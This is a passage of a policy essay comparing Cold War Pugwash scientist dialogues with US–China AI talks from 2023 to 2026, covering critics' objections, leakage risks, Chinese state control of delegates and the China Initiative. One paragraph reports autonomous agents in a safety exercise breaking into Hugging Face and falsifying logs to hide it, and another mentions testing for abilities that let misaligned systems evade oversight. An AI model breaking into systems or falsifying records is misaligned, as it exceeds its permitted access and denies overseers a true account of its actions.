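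By then Johnson had another reason to dislike Pugwash. He was sending large numbers of American troops to Vietnam, and scientists at the conferences were criticizing the war. Their criticism cannot explain much in September 1964, before the main American build-up, but it probably mattered more than Dodd from 1965 onward. In 1967 Alexander Rich feared that Bertrand Russell's campaign against the war was hurting Pugwash. Russell had organized a mock trial of Johnson, and Rich thought the bad publicity might make it harder to get strong letters of recommendation from influential people, including several senators.

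Johnson also disliked taking foreign policy advice from scientists of any kind. He thought they should work on raising living standards at home as part of his Great Society program. Rubinson finds that Johnson increasingly ignored the President's Science Advisory Committee on nuclear weapons, although Eisenhower and Kennedy had relied on it heavily. Its members were the government's own advisers, and much of their work was on military technology. Since even this committee lost influence, Pugwash might have lost it too without being called a communist front.

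Pugwash lost its best connection to the White House when Wiesner left early in 1964. Later, as the two governments negotiated more often, they needed private go-betweens less. According to Rubinson, Feld told an interviewer in 1981 that interest in Pugwash had faded under détente because the two sides could talk in many other places.

Johnson withdrew his public approval of Pugwash and much of his attention, but some contact between its scientists and the government continued. The State Department kept briefing delegates and arguing with them about their statements, and the Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash met in Moscow in 1967 with well-connected Americans present. Rubinson's claim that the accusations encouraged Johnson to cut off connections between Pugwash scientists and the government is therefore too strong if it means all contact. The charges best explain why Johnson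 first refused a greeting, while Vietnam and his view of scientists better explain why he stayed distant.

### The break with Eaton

The American organizers tried to protect themselves in 1960 by getting rid of Cyrus Eaton. When the Continuing Committee discussed him that June, its members feared his influence with newspapers and officials. Cecil Powell wanted to avoid "any formal break". Topchiev thought an efficient press officer could correct any false impressions Eaton created.

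After newspapers reported in September that Eaton's scientists would be meeting in Moscow, the committee's three American members, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, published a letter. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided what the scientists discussed, that he could not sponsor any more of them, and that he could attend only as a guest. They would also have liked to drop the name Pugwash, which reminded people of him. In 1962 the committee settled on "Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs" and let each national group shorten it as it liked, but people went on saying "Pugwash".

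Sachse argues that the conferences could become a channel between governments only under the conditions the Americans had insisted on, including private meetings and strict limits on Eaton's publicity. These conditions may have reassured cautious advisers. But Wiesner had told the committee several days before the break that official support now seemed possible, and Kennedy's victory put Pugwash participants in the White House regardless of what Eaton did. The break did not satisfy the critics either, and eight months later the Senate staff still made Eaton's money and opinions part of their case.

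The accusations also cost the dialogues money. In 1963 the American group estimated it needed $50,000 for the year and asked about thirty foundations for help. At least twenty-two turned it down or did not reply. In 1964 it could send only $3,900 to Rotblat's office in London, less than half what it had hoped to give. Grants from the Ford Foundation later eased the shortage.

Brown wrote in 1964 that the larger foundations were "jittery and reluctant to help", evidently because he thought controversy was frightening them. The foundations gave ordinary reasons. Rockefeller said it did not support conferences, and Sloan said it had more urgent projects. Some may have preferred not to mention politics in a letter, but they also had many other good causes to fund. Feld reported in 1965 that most of the group's old supporters were now spending their money on civil rights. The Americans did not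 keep strictly to their break with Eaton. His wife gave $500 in 1963, and a fundraiser asked Eaton himself for money again in 1967.

### Feld's answer

Feld usually treated charges of communist influence as a nuisance. In April 1966 Long told him that Italian friends of James Perkins, the president of Cornell, had seen a poster for a Pugwash meeting and thought that communists had taken over Pugwash in Italy. Feld, one of the speakers at the meeting, went through the names and found one certain communist, a Pole, and several people he was sure were not communists. He said that one of the Italians among them had long been "a thorn in the side of the Communists". He concluded that Perkins's friends were "more than somewhat biased" and did nothing further.

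This was a sensible way to deal with a rumour, and it saved a small group from spending its time on loyalty checks. Feld took State Department complaints more seriously, but he would not let officials decide what Pugwash could publish. Rubinson concludes that the Americans gave up political influence to keep their independence. They could not easily have done otherwise, because many European members already suspected that Washington was manipulating the group.

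Feld was less relaxed about starting a new dialogue. In 1966 Y. T. Li, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Feld found the idea "extremely interesting" but expected the government to oppose any project that assumed Americans and communists had some interests in common. He thought this opposition would also deter the Ford and Rockefeller foundations. He could only suggest holding the meetings in France, Denmark, Romania or Canada.

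Rubinson could not establish whether the group ever met. If it did not, American anti-communism may have prevented a dialogue that no senator had attacked. But Li would have had trouble in Beijing too. In another chapter of Kraft and Sachse, Gordon Barrett found that Chinese officials had already turned against Pugwash in 1960 because they thought the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain dominated it. The Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and Chinese scientists did not return to the conferences until 1985.

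### Pauling's lawsuits

Linus Pauling sued several publications for libel, including the conservative magazine *National Review*, which had repeatedly called him a communist sympathizer. In April 1966 he thanked Feld for a copy of Rotblat's history of Pugwash, which had been useful in the *National Review* case.

Pauling's libel suits went well at first. Then, in 1964, the Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that a public official could win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only by proving that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts soon applied the same test to other public figures, which made it much harder for Pauling to win, even when he could show that an accusation was false.

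A court could do little for Pugwash. Pauling sued to defend his own reputation, and a verdict in his favour would not have settled whether Moscow used the conferences for propaganda. No one could sue Dodd for his Senate speeches, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from legal action over what they say there. The Pugwash leaders avoided publicity and could barely pay for their own meetings, so they had little reason to follow Pauling's example.

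### SANE's purge

The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned for a test ban, gave Dodd much more of what he wanted. In May 1960, shortly before a large SANE rally in New York, his subcommittee questioned the rally's organizer, Henry Abrams. Abrams refused to say whether he had been a communist, and SANE's co-chairman, Norman Cousins, dismissed him. The board then announced that communists were not welcome as members and required local chapters to accept the policy.

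The decision split SANE. Pauling resigned as a sponsor, other prominent supporters left in protest, and the organization lost many of its chapters in the New York area, where it had been strongest. The committed campaigners it lost included people who were not communists but objected to a political test for membership.

Cousins kept his access to the government. He later met Khrushchev and carried messages between him and Kennedy during the test ban negotiations. The purge may have made Cousins more acceptable as a go-between, but Wiesner and other Pugwash scientists had access to the Kennedy administration without a purge.

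Pugwash could not have copied SANE's rule, because Pugwash existed to bring communists and non-communists together. Its committee did make a smaller concession during Pauling's dispute with Dodd's subcommittee. In June 1960, Topchiev asked the committee to send Pauling a message of solidarity. It declined, and in September it still thought such a message inappropriate.

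## What do opponents of US–China AI dialogues object to?

Senator Dodd and his staff attacked private meetings of scientists, whereas recent critics of dialogue with China on artificial intelligence, including Senator Richard Blumenthal and the commentator Gordon Chang, have mainly objected to talks between the two governments. They argue that Beijing would not keep an agreement, that American technology would leak, and that limits on AI would help China catch up. Some sceptics still want the governments to talk, as long as they sign nothing.

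### The official talks, 2023–26

After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023, President Joe Biden said the two countries would arrange meetings of experts on AI risk and safety. The Washington Times (2023) reported the next day that critics were warning him not to trust Beijing.

The governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. The two sides wanted to discuss different things, as Singer explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Track II meetings continued alongside the official ones. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for instance, Chinese and Western scientists discuss how to prevent AI catastrophes.

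President Donald Trump resumed the official talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade consultations in the United States. The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the two sides.

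Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China–US AI Dialogue and said it would cover risks and benefits. Both governments also said they would create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

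They had a recent example of such an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. If an agent did the same to a Chinese or American water system, the break-in could look like a deliberate attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. UDN reported that officials would hold the next round of the dialogue on the 27th, apparently of November, but it is unclear whether they did. Defence officials did meet, in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces,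 according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

In Congress, many Democrats wanted Trump to go further. On 18 September, a group of House Democrats urged him to pursue AI diplomacy with Beijing (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues then asked for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

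### Would Beijing keep an agreement?

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and did not see a path to cooperation. The senators Semafor interviewed did not split along party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks because he thought the two leading countries in AI needed "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details first.

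After the 2023 summit, Chang, a senior fellow at the Gatestone Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that any agreement would be unenforceable because checking it would require each country to monitor the other's military software, which neither was likely to allow.

The fullest version of this argument comes from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that favours dialogue. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May 2026 summit, warns that talks can turn into treaties that bind only the side that obeys them. It gives two examples. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew from the system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a ban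 that Mikhail Millionshchikov had listed among Pugwash's achievements, and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

R Street thinks AI would be even harder to control than battleships. Counting a model's parameters, the internal values it learns during training, is not a reliable way to measure what it can do. A research program that obeys a treaty may also look the same as one that breaks it.

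The Soviet example is more worrying than the Japanese one, because Japan left openly and its rivals could respond. But parameters are a poor thing to count, because inspectors could much more easily find the large data centres full of specialized chips where developers train the most capable models. Inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were doing, so R Street's objection would apply to a treaty on how companies train or test their models.

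This objection applies much less to the dialogue that the governments have set up. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An incident channel does not require either side to give up a technology. If Beijing failed to report an accident, Washington would be little worse off than without the channel, provided it did not treat silence as proof that nothing had happened.

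A false message could do more harm. A government that had attacked a hospital's computers could use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent, and the other government would need a way to check the claim. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks a hotline could be a step in the right direction, but he pointed out in November that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way. The channel would therefore work best if each side also investigated for itself.

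The Shenzhen understanding on military AI shows what worries the critics. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech news portal Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

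Chang warned in 2023 that an unenforceable agreement might lead the United States to give up the advantages of AI in aiming conventional weapons. The Shenzhen understanding comes closer to that outcome than a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments have not settled how much human approval the understanding requires. If a commander only has to approve an operation as a whole, American forces would give up very little, but if someone has to confirm every strike, the side that kept its word might fight more slowly than the side that did not. The vague wording makes the promise easy to keep, but also makes a violation hard to identify.

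Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, drew a different conclusion from the weakness of such promises. In 2023 he said that nothing Xi told Biden would bind the next two presidents, and called for an American law to keep a human in control of nuclear launches. A law would outlast a summit, but it would also bind the United States whatever China did. People who fear one-sided limits could still judge each limit on its merits, and a rule against letting a machine start a nuclear war is probably worth having even if China doesn't adopt one.

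Distrust can also be a reason to talk. In 2023, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation thought the Chinese government was lying, and he wanted Biden to tell Xi, publicly and privately, that the United States would respond strongly if China used AI to interfere in the 2024 elections. R Street likewise recommends regular communication, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a success.

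Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, also has modest expectations. He said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. But he thought dialogue could still help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology also argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

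### What might the talks give away?

Blumenthal also told Semafor that a dialogue would probably "involve intellectual property theft", but he did not explain how. Chang described one indirect route for technology transfer. If the governments reached an agreement, he said, companies would argue that the two countries trusted each other enough to do business together safely, and technology would then flow to the country that lacked it.

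The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, thinks Track II talks could reduce the risks of advanced AI, but it also considers the more direct danger that someone gives information away in a meeting. Its paper *Topics for Track IIs* separates two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing to the other side how advanced a country's or company's AI already is. A participant could do the second without the first, for example by mentioning that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network.

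IAPS then lists subjects, mostly concerning rules, that it considers useful and unlikely to cause either kind of leak. Participants could compare how companies assess risks before releasing a model, how they use outside auditors, and what they have learned from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They could also compare national regulations, discuss which risks need international agreements, and look for "red lines" that no developer should cross. Another subject is how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to other countries, including what researchers should publish and whether the world needs an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

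The list also includes possible routes to a catastrophic accident and recent research on AI risks. For safety techniques, IAPS recommends those with low "capabilities externalities", meaning they do little to make a system more powerful. Its examples are methods for keeping AI systems safe when they interact, preventing them from seeking too much influence, and detecting when one may be behaving dangerously.

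The most technical item is the hardest to defend. IAPS would let participants share details of how they test for abilities that could help a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) evade oversight. A Chinese laboratory that ran such tests might catch a dangerous model before it escaped control, which would benefit Americans too. But a tester who explains how to reveal a model's hidden ability may also be explaining how to make the model more useful to an attacker.

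Singer, whose proposals concern official talks, is stricter about such details. He wants the two governments to discuss how to organize tests and red teams, but not how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or what specialist knowledge developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He recommends that American officials prepare with the companies that build the models, since they know best what would be sensitive, but remember that the companies have their own interests.

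These limits are a good answer to the claim that any serious conversation must reveal secrets. They are less useful when a participant talks carelessly between sessions, and, as at Pugwash, the best-informed participants have the most to reveal.

Companies can also refuse requests. Semafor noted a *New York Times* report that Anthropic, an American AI developer, had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its new model, Mythos. The request gives some support to those who worry about what Chinese institutions want from American developers, but the refusal shows that an American company can talk to a Chinese institution, or at least hear from it, without handing over its technology.

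The incident channel could also expose sensitive information. To persuade Beijing that a break-in was an accident, Washington might have to say which model was responsible, what its developers had asked it to do and how it got out of control. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. He also said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. A high threshold would protect more secrets, but it would also exclude smaller incidents that might give early warning of a larger one.

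### Does Beijing want safety, or chips?

Singer supports dialogue but agrees with the critics that Beijing has used it to seek relief from US export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China. He thinks Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax these controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. He says it was right to reject one in 2024.

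Such a deal is easier to imagine because the new dialogue is part of the trade consultations. If the same officials negotiate tariffs and AI safety in the same round, they can more easily offer a concession on one for progress on the other. R Street raised a related concern in May, saying that the Treasury had "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety" and might negotiate commitments mainly because they would look good at the end of a summit.

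The Commerce Department, though, further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The new rules also covered chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organizations rent computing power. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. He has an interest in saying that the president gave nothing away, but critics can check the new restrictions. The restrictions also count against Chang's prediction that an agreement would make technology flow more freely.

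Senators could dislike the chip trade and still be open to the dialogue. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the controls during Xi's September visit. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, and Senator Elizabeth Warren held a news conference on the issue with Kim, who had told Semafor in May that he was open to AI talks.

Beijing could also use talk of safety to slow American developers. R Street argues that if the United States agreed to limit its AI companies, other countries could catch up or move ahead. Chang says of cooperation in general that the United States has little to learn from China because it is ahead, while China has a lot to learn from it.

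A country can benefit from its rival's safety measures without learning anything from them, so Chang's argument would settle the matter only if the purpose of the talks were to exchange technology. Singer expects Chinese models soon to be about as capable as the American models that have found security flaws experts had missed for decades. People could misuse those models against American banks regardless of where they were developed. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, applied the same argument to China's interests. In *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) quote him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do".

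R Street's criticism applies more strongly to the proposal for a mutual pause. The United States would lose part of its lead if China secretly kept working during a pause, and the governments have no agreed way to detect that. But the senators who asked Trump to consider a pause had their own reasons to worry about AI, and their request is not evidence of Chinese manipulation unless someone can show that Beijing gave them the idea. Trump seems unlikely to agree to a pause. At the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

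### Who speaks for each side?

R Street and Singer both criticize Beijing for sending diplomats to the Biden-era talks instead of engineers and scientists. They object that the Chinese delegates could not discuss the technical risks in any depth. This differs from the complaint that Chinese delegates follow orders, since diplomats in an official negotiation, including American ones, are supposed to speak for their government.

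R Street sees the same weakness on the American side now that the Treasury leads it. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Finance ministry officials could arrange such an exchange but would need specialists to carry it out. Triolo suggested that each government assign technical staff to the incident channel, perhaps from its existing AI safety institution. If both did so, they would answer much of R Street's complaint without signing a treaty.

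Party control is a more serious problem in unofficial meetings, where people attend as individuals. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, invited two Chinese specialists, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to discuss the risks of AI. Both work for state institutions, so Americans could reasonably ask how far either could disagree with Beijing. Opponents of the invitation would have to argue that the guests might mislead their listeners or lend respectability to the Chinese government's position, because such an invitation gives China no agreement to break and no chip licence to bargain for.

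Listeners can take a speaker's employer into account, and they can sometimes check what he says. Singer mentions that the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. This is a reason to think that some Chinese researchers take the dangers seriously and that Americans can learn from their work, though it doesn't show that the Chinese government would keep a promise.

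The objections from Blumenthal, Chang and R Street were about governments and companies. None of the three named a scientists' meeting or accused a particular researcher of serving Beijing, though others may have. Their distrust of official talks is not enough to count them as opponents of Track II talks. R Street's argument about treaties hardly applies to scientists, who cannot sign them. Of the main objections, only leakage clearly applies to both kinds of meeting, and IAPS, which raised it, supports Track II.

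### Are the Americans naive or compromised?

Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, came closest to charging that Americans are compromised. He told Fox News after the 2023 summit that the United States had no leverage over China. Leading American AI companies might have some, he said, but they had an incentive to trade it for access to the Chinese market. He concluded that no deal with China made sense.

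Picarsic was describing a conflict of interest, which can affect even people who understand China well. That conflict is a good reason not to let companies decide what the United States should offer, but a weaker reason to keep them out of the preparations, because officials need their expertise to know what to protect. His argument has little bearing on university scientists, who usually have no products to sell in China. He did not claim that a donor had compromised a scientists' dialogue, and a critic who did would need to show who paid for it and what the donor got in return.

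Suspicion of Nvidia grew sharply in November 2026, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, through a personal relationship with a woman. Nvidia's board ordered an independent investigation, and Huang resigned. China called the allegations groundless, and Trump said he believed Huang's statement that he hadn't known the woman was under any suspicion. When IANS published *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* on 11 November, no investigation had established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that Nvidia had lost any secrets.

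The allegations concerned a businessman's private life and had no known connection with an AI dialogue. Schumer used them to call for a vote on three bills that would restrict China's access to American technology. He also demanded a briefing for the intelligence committees on Chinese efforts to get information from American AI companies. Warren and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Commerce Department to close loopholes in the export controls. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent said the allegations did not come up.

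## How well does the Cold War comparison hold?

China took part in Pugwash from 1957, so historians can study directly how Beijing managed private talks among scientists instead of inferring it from Soviet practice. The Chinese evidence supports the charge of state control about as well as the Soviet evidence does. The comparison is weaker for intelligence gathering, because companies now hold much of the most valuable knowledge about AI. The modern evidence of American naivety is stronger than anything from Pugwash, though it comes from talks about foreign policy, not AI.

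### Zhou Peiyuan at Pugwash

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University, attended the first Pugwash conference, was the only Chinese participant at the second and fourth, and led a delegation to Moscow in 1960. According to Gordon Barrett's chapter *Minding the Gap* in Kraft and Sachse, foreign affairs officials chose him for these meetings, prepared him and debriefed him afterwards.

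*China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (Barrett, 2018) uses newly available Chinese archives to examine what Beijing wanted from Pugwash. Senior party officials helped choose the scientists, shape their message and set their aims. The scientists were to win over sympathetic foreign colleagues, show solidarity with the Soviet Union and, in 1960, possibly open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Jerome Wiesner and other Americans also hoped that Pugwash would become a channel between governments, so Beijing's aims could be compatible with theirs even though it controlled its delegates.

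Beijing could also end the contact. Chinese officials had turned against Pugwash some months before the Moscow conference, and sent a delegation mainly to appear united with the Soviet Union. The American organizers then broke with Cyrus Eaton to protect Pugwash from its critics at home. The break gave Beijing another reason to stay away, because Eaton had attacked American policy on China. As late as 1962, Chinese officials cited it as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

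Members of Pugwash spent the next 25 years trying to bring China back. In 1965 the Oxford chemist Dorothy Hodgkin and the American biophysicist Alexander Rich planned an informal meeting in Ghana that would not use the Pugwash name. China's ambassador there was noncommittal, and in February 1966 a coup overthrew the Ghanaian president, who had supported the plan. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed even without the coup, since the Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and China's new atomic bomb.

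Letters did not help much, because officials handled Zhou's foreign correspondence. In February 1977 Hodgkin, by then president of Pugwash, sent him a personal note. Zhou replied with the same political themes he was using in articles for the Chinese press and said he was too busy to go abroad that year.

Two years later, the Soviet side tried to use Pugwash against China. After Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in February 1979, the head of the Soviet Pugwash committee called for an appeal to the Chinese government and wrote that its ideology contradicted the movement's aims. Hodgkin and her colleagues did not want to be used in the quarrel. They proposed a meeting of scientists from the countries involved, but Vietnam and China set conditions that made it impossible.

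In the summer of 1979, Zhou was travelling in Europe with official delegations. On 13 July, in the canteen of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, Victor Weisskopf introduced him to Martin Kaplan, the secretary-general of Pugwash. Zhou took Kaplan aside, apparently to apologize for having no time to meet, and they talked for less than eight minutes. Zhou said that China could not return yet but might soon come to one of the large conferences. He advised against small meetings about a particular political issue and suggested informal conversations at big physics conferences instead.

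The account comes from Kaplan, and nothing Zhou said contradicted Chinese policy. But he took some political risk by saying it in private, and that risk is better evidence of a delegate's own interest in the dialogue than Aleksandr Topchiev's reports to the Soviet leadership are.

China returned in 1985, as part of a government peace campaign before the United Nations' International Year of Peace. At the conference in Campinas, Brazil, Zhou gave a speech that mostly restated Chinese policy. He attended with Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had worked on China's hydrogen bomb, and Zhu Shanqing, from an association with ties to the party's International Liaison Department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. Barrett finds that the Chinese authorities had justified both taking part and staying away by their propaganda value since 1957.

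The contacts still lasted. Zhou joined the Pugwash Council, and Pugwash met in Beijing in 1991. By the end of the 1980s, the US National Academy of Sciences was regularly discussing arms control with a state-linked peace association that Zhou had headed at its founding. In *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, Barrett argues that even meetings held for propaganda and networking gave scientists real opportunities to discuss their research, and a review of the book finds this argument convincing.

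### Vetting and travel today

Staff of China's state universities and institutes still generally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work, and party officials at the institution help decide whether to grant it. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met.

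If the newspaper was right, the Chinese government fears leaks, as the American critics do, and its debriefings resemble those that Topchiev and Zhou went through. But nobody appears to have published instructions for a Chinese AI delegation like the twelve pages the Soviet delegates took to Lac Beauport. The argument that the Chinese government controls its participants today therefore depends on how the Chinese system works in general, and a critic who claimed that a particular participant had a script would need more evidence.

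### Intelligence officers as scholars

Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has made the most serious case that Chinese intelligence uses policy dialogues. In *'Spies and Lies'*, an interview with Kuo (2023), he said that the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank, had since its founding secretly belonged to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. The MSS bureau that ran it specialized in influencing foreign elites. Its officers met foreign scholars, diplomats, politicians and business people while posing as think-tank staff. The American embassy treated many of these officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables.

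One of these officers was Ding Huisong, whom Joske discusses with Lee in the interview *How China’s state security controls its narrative in the West*. Foreigners knew Ding as a scholar and vice president of the forum, and he presented himself as a liberal within the party. Joske also relies on Chinese registration records. According to The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise*, the forum listed an address that two magazines and two front groups under the same MSS bureau had previously used. The shared address would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more persuasive because a career intelligence officer helped lead the forum.

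The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large research institute, is another such body. The MSS knows it as its 11th Bureau, according to a review of Joske's book in the Hamiltonian Journal. The review also lists RAND Corporation employees among the people who unwittingly took part in MSS operations.

If Joske is right, the China Reform Forum was fully a front organization, which Pugwash was not. The KGB placed an informant in meetings that other people had organized, whereas the MSS ran the Chinese institution that issued the invitations. Joske says that officers behind the forum also ran agents in the United States and tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met. Those claims go well beyond what historians have found about Vladimir Pavlichenko.

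Their main message was that China would rise peacefully and inevitably become more liberal. Joske argues that the message worked, and that Washington adopted its policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" partly in response to contacts with the forum. Lüscher and Rubinson do not draw a comparable link between a Pugwash statement and American policy.

Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, accepts that the MSS penetrated these exchanges but doubts that this changed the policy. In *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (2023), he points out that in the early 2000s China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea and had not begun regular incursions into Japanese-controlled waters. The US government was also preoccupied with terrorism and with wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It had its own reasons to believe in a peaceful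 China, and some evidence for that belief.

Ku's objection weakens Joske's claim about the effect of the deception, but not his evidence that it took place. Ku wants the meetings to continue, as long as Americans apply an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese participants tell them. Neither man gives an example from a dialogue on AI.

### The China Initiative

During the Cold War, the FBI mainly monitored American scientists, and the State Department sometimes stopped them from traveling abroad. In 2018 the Justice Department began a more aggressive campaign, the China Initiative, which covered espionage, technology theft and other threats from the Chinese government. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics under it, according to the South China Morning Post's *US professor Feng ‘Franklin’ Tao wins reversal of conviction*.

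The best-known academic cases were mostly about whether researchers had disclosed their ties to China, and several of them failed. Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, recalls two. Anming Hu was acquitted in September 2021 because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA. The charges against Gang Chen were dropped the following January, after 371 days that he called a living hell.

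The case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took longer to resolve. Prosecutors accused him of hiding work he had done in China, and a jury convicted him in April 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, as ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher* reports. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September. In July 2024 an appeals court voted two to one to reverse the remaining conviction because prosecutors had not presented enough evidence.

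Other prosecutions ended in convictions. *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas 2022) describes a materials scientist at Texas A&M University who admitted making false statements to NASA in a grant application. He was sentenced to the 13 months in prison he had already served, ordered to repay $86,876 and fined $20,000. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, received a year's probation and a $600 fine for failing to report a Chinese bank account on his tax returns, but a jury acquitted him of lying to the National Science Foundation. CSET's *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* reports that the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber was convicted of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and of failing to report income from a Chinese university.

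No court convicted any of these six of passing secrets to China. They are not a representative sample, and the Initiative also produced convictions for economic espionage. But CSET analyst Emily Weinstein argued that the department should keep research integrity separate from espionage, because treating a case like Lieber's as part of a campaign against spies did "more harm than good".

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Justice Department's China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. His division would now supervise academic cases and consider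 whether the researcher had acted intentionally, whether the omission mattered, and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected past omissions would be less likely to face prosecution.

Five days later, Senator Charles Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected in a letter to Olsen, pointing out that 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This was a good reason to give Chinese espionage priority, but it did not address the criticism of the grant cases, most of which alleged no espionage.

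In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, instructed the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Lawmakers dropped the instruction in January 2026, after 82 organizations backed a letter opposing it.

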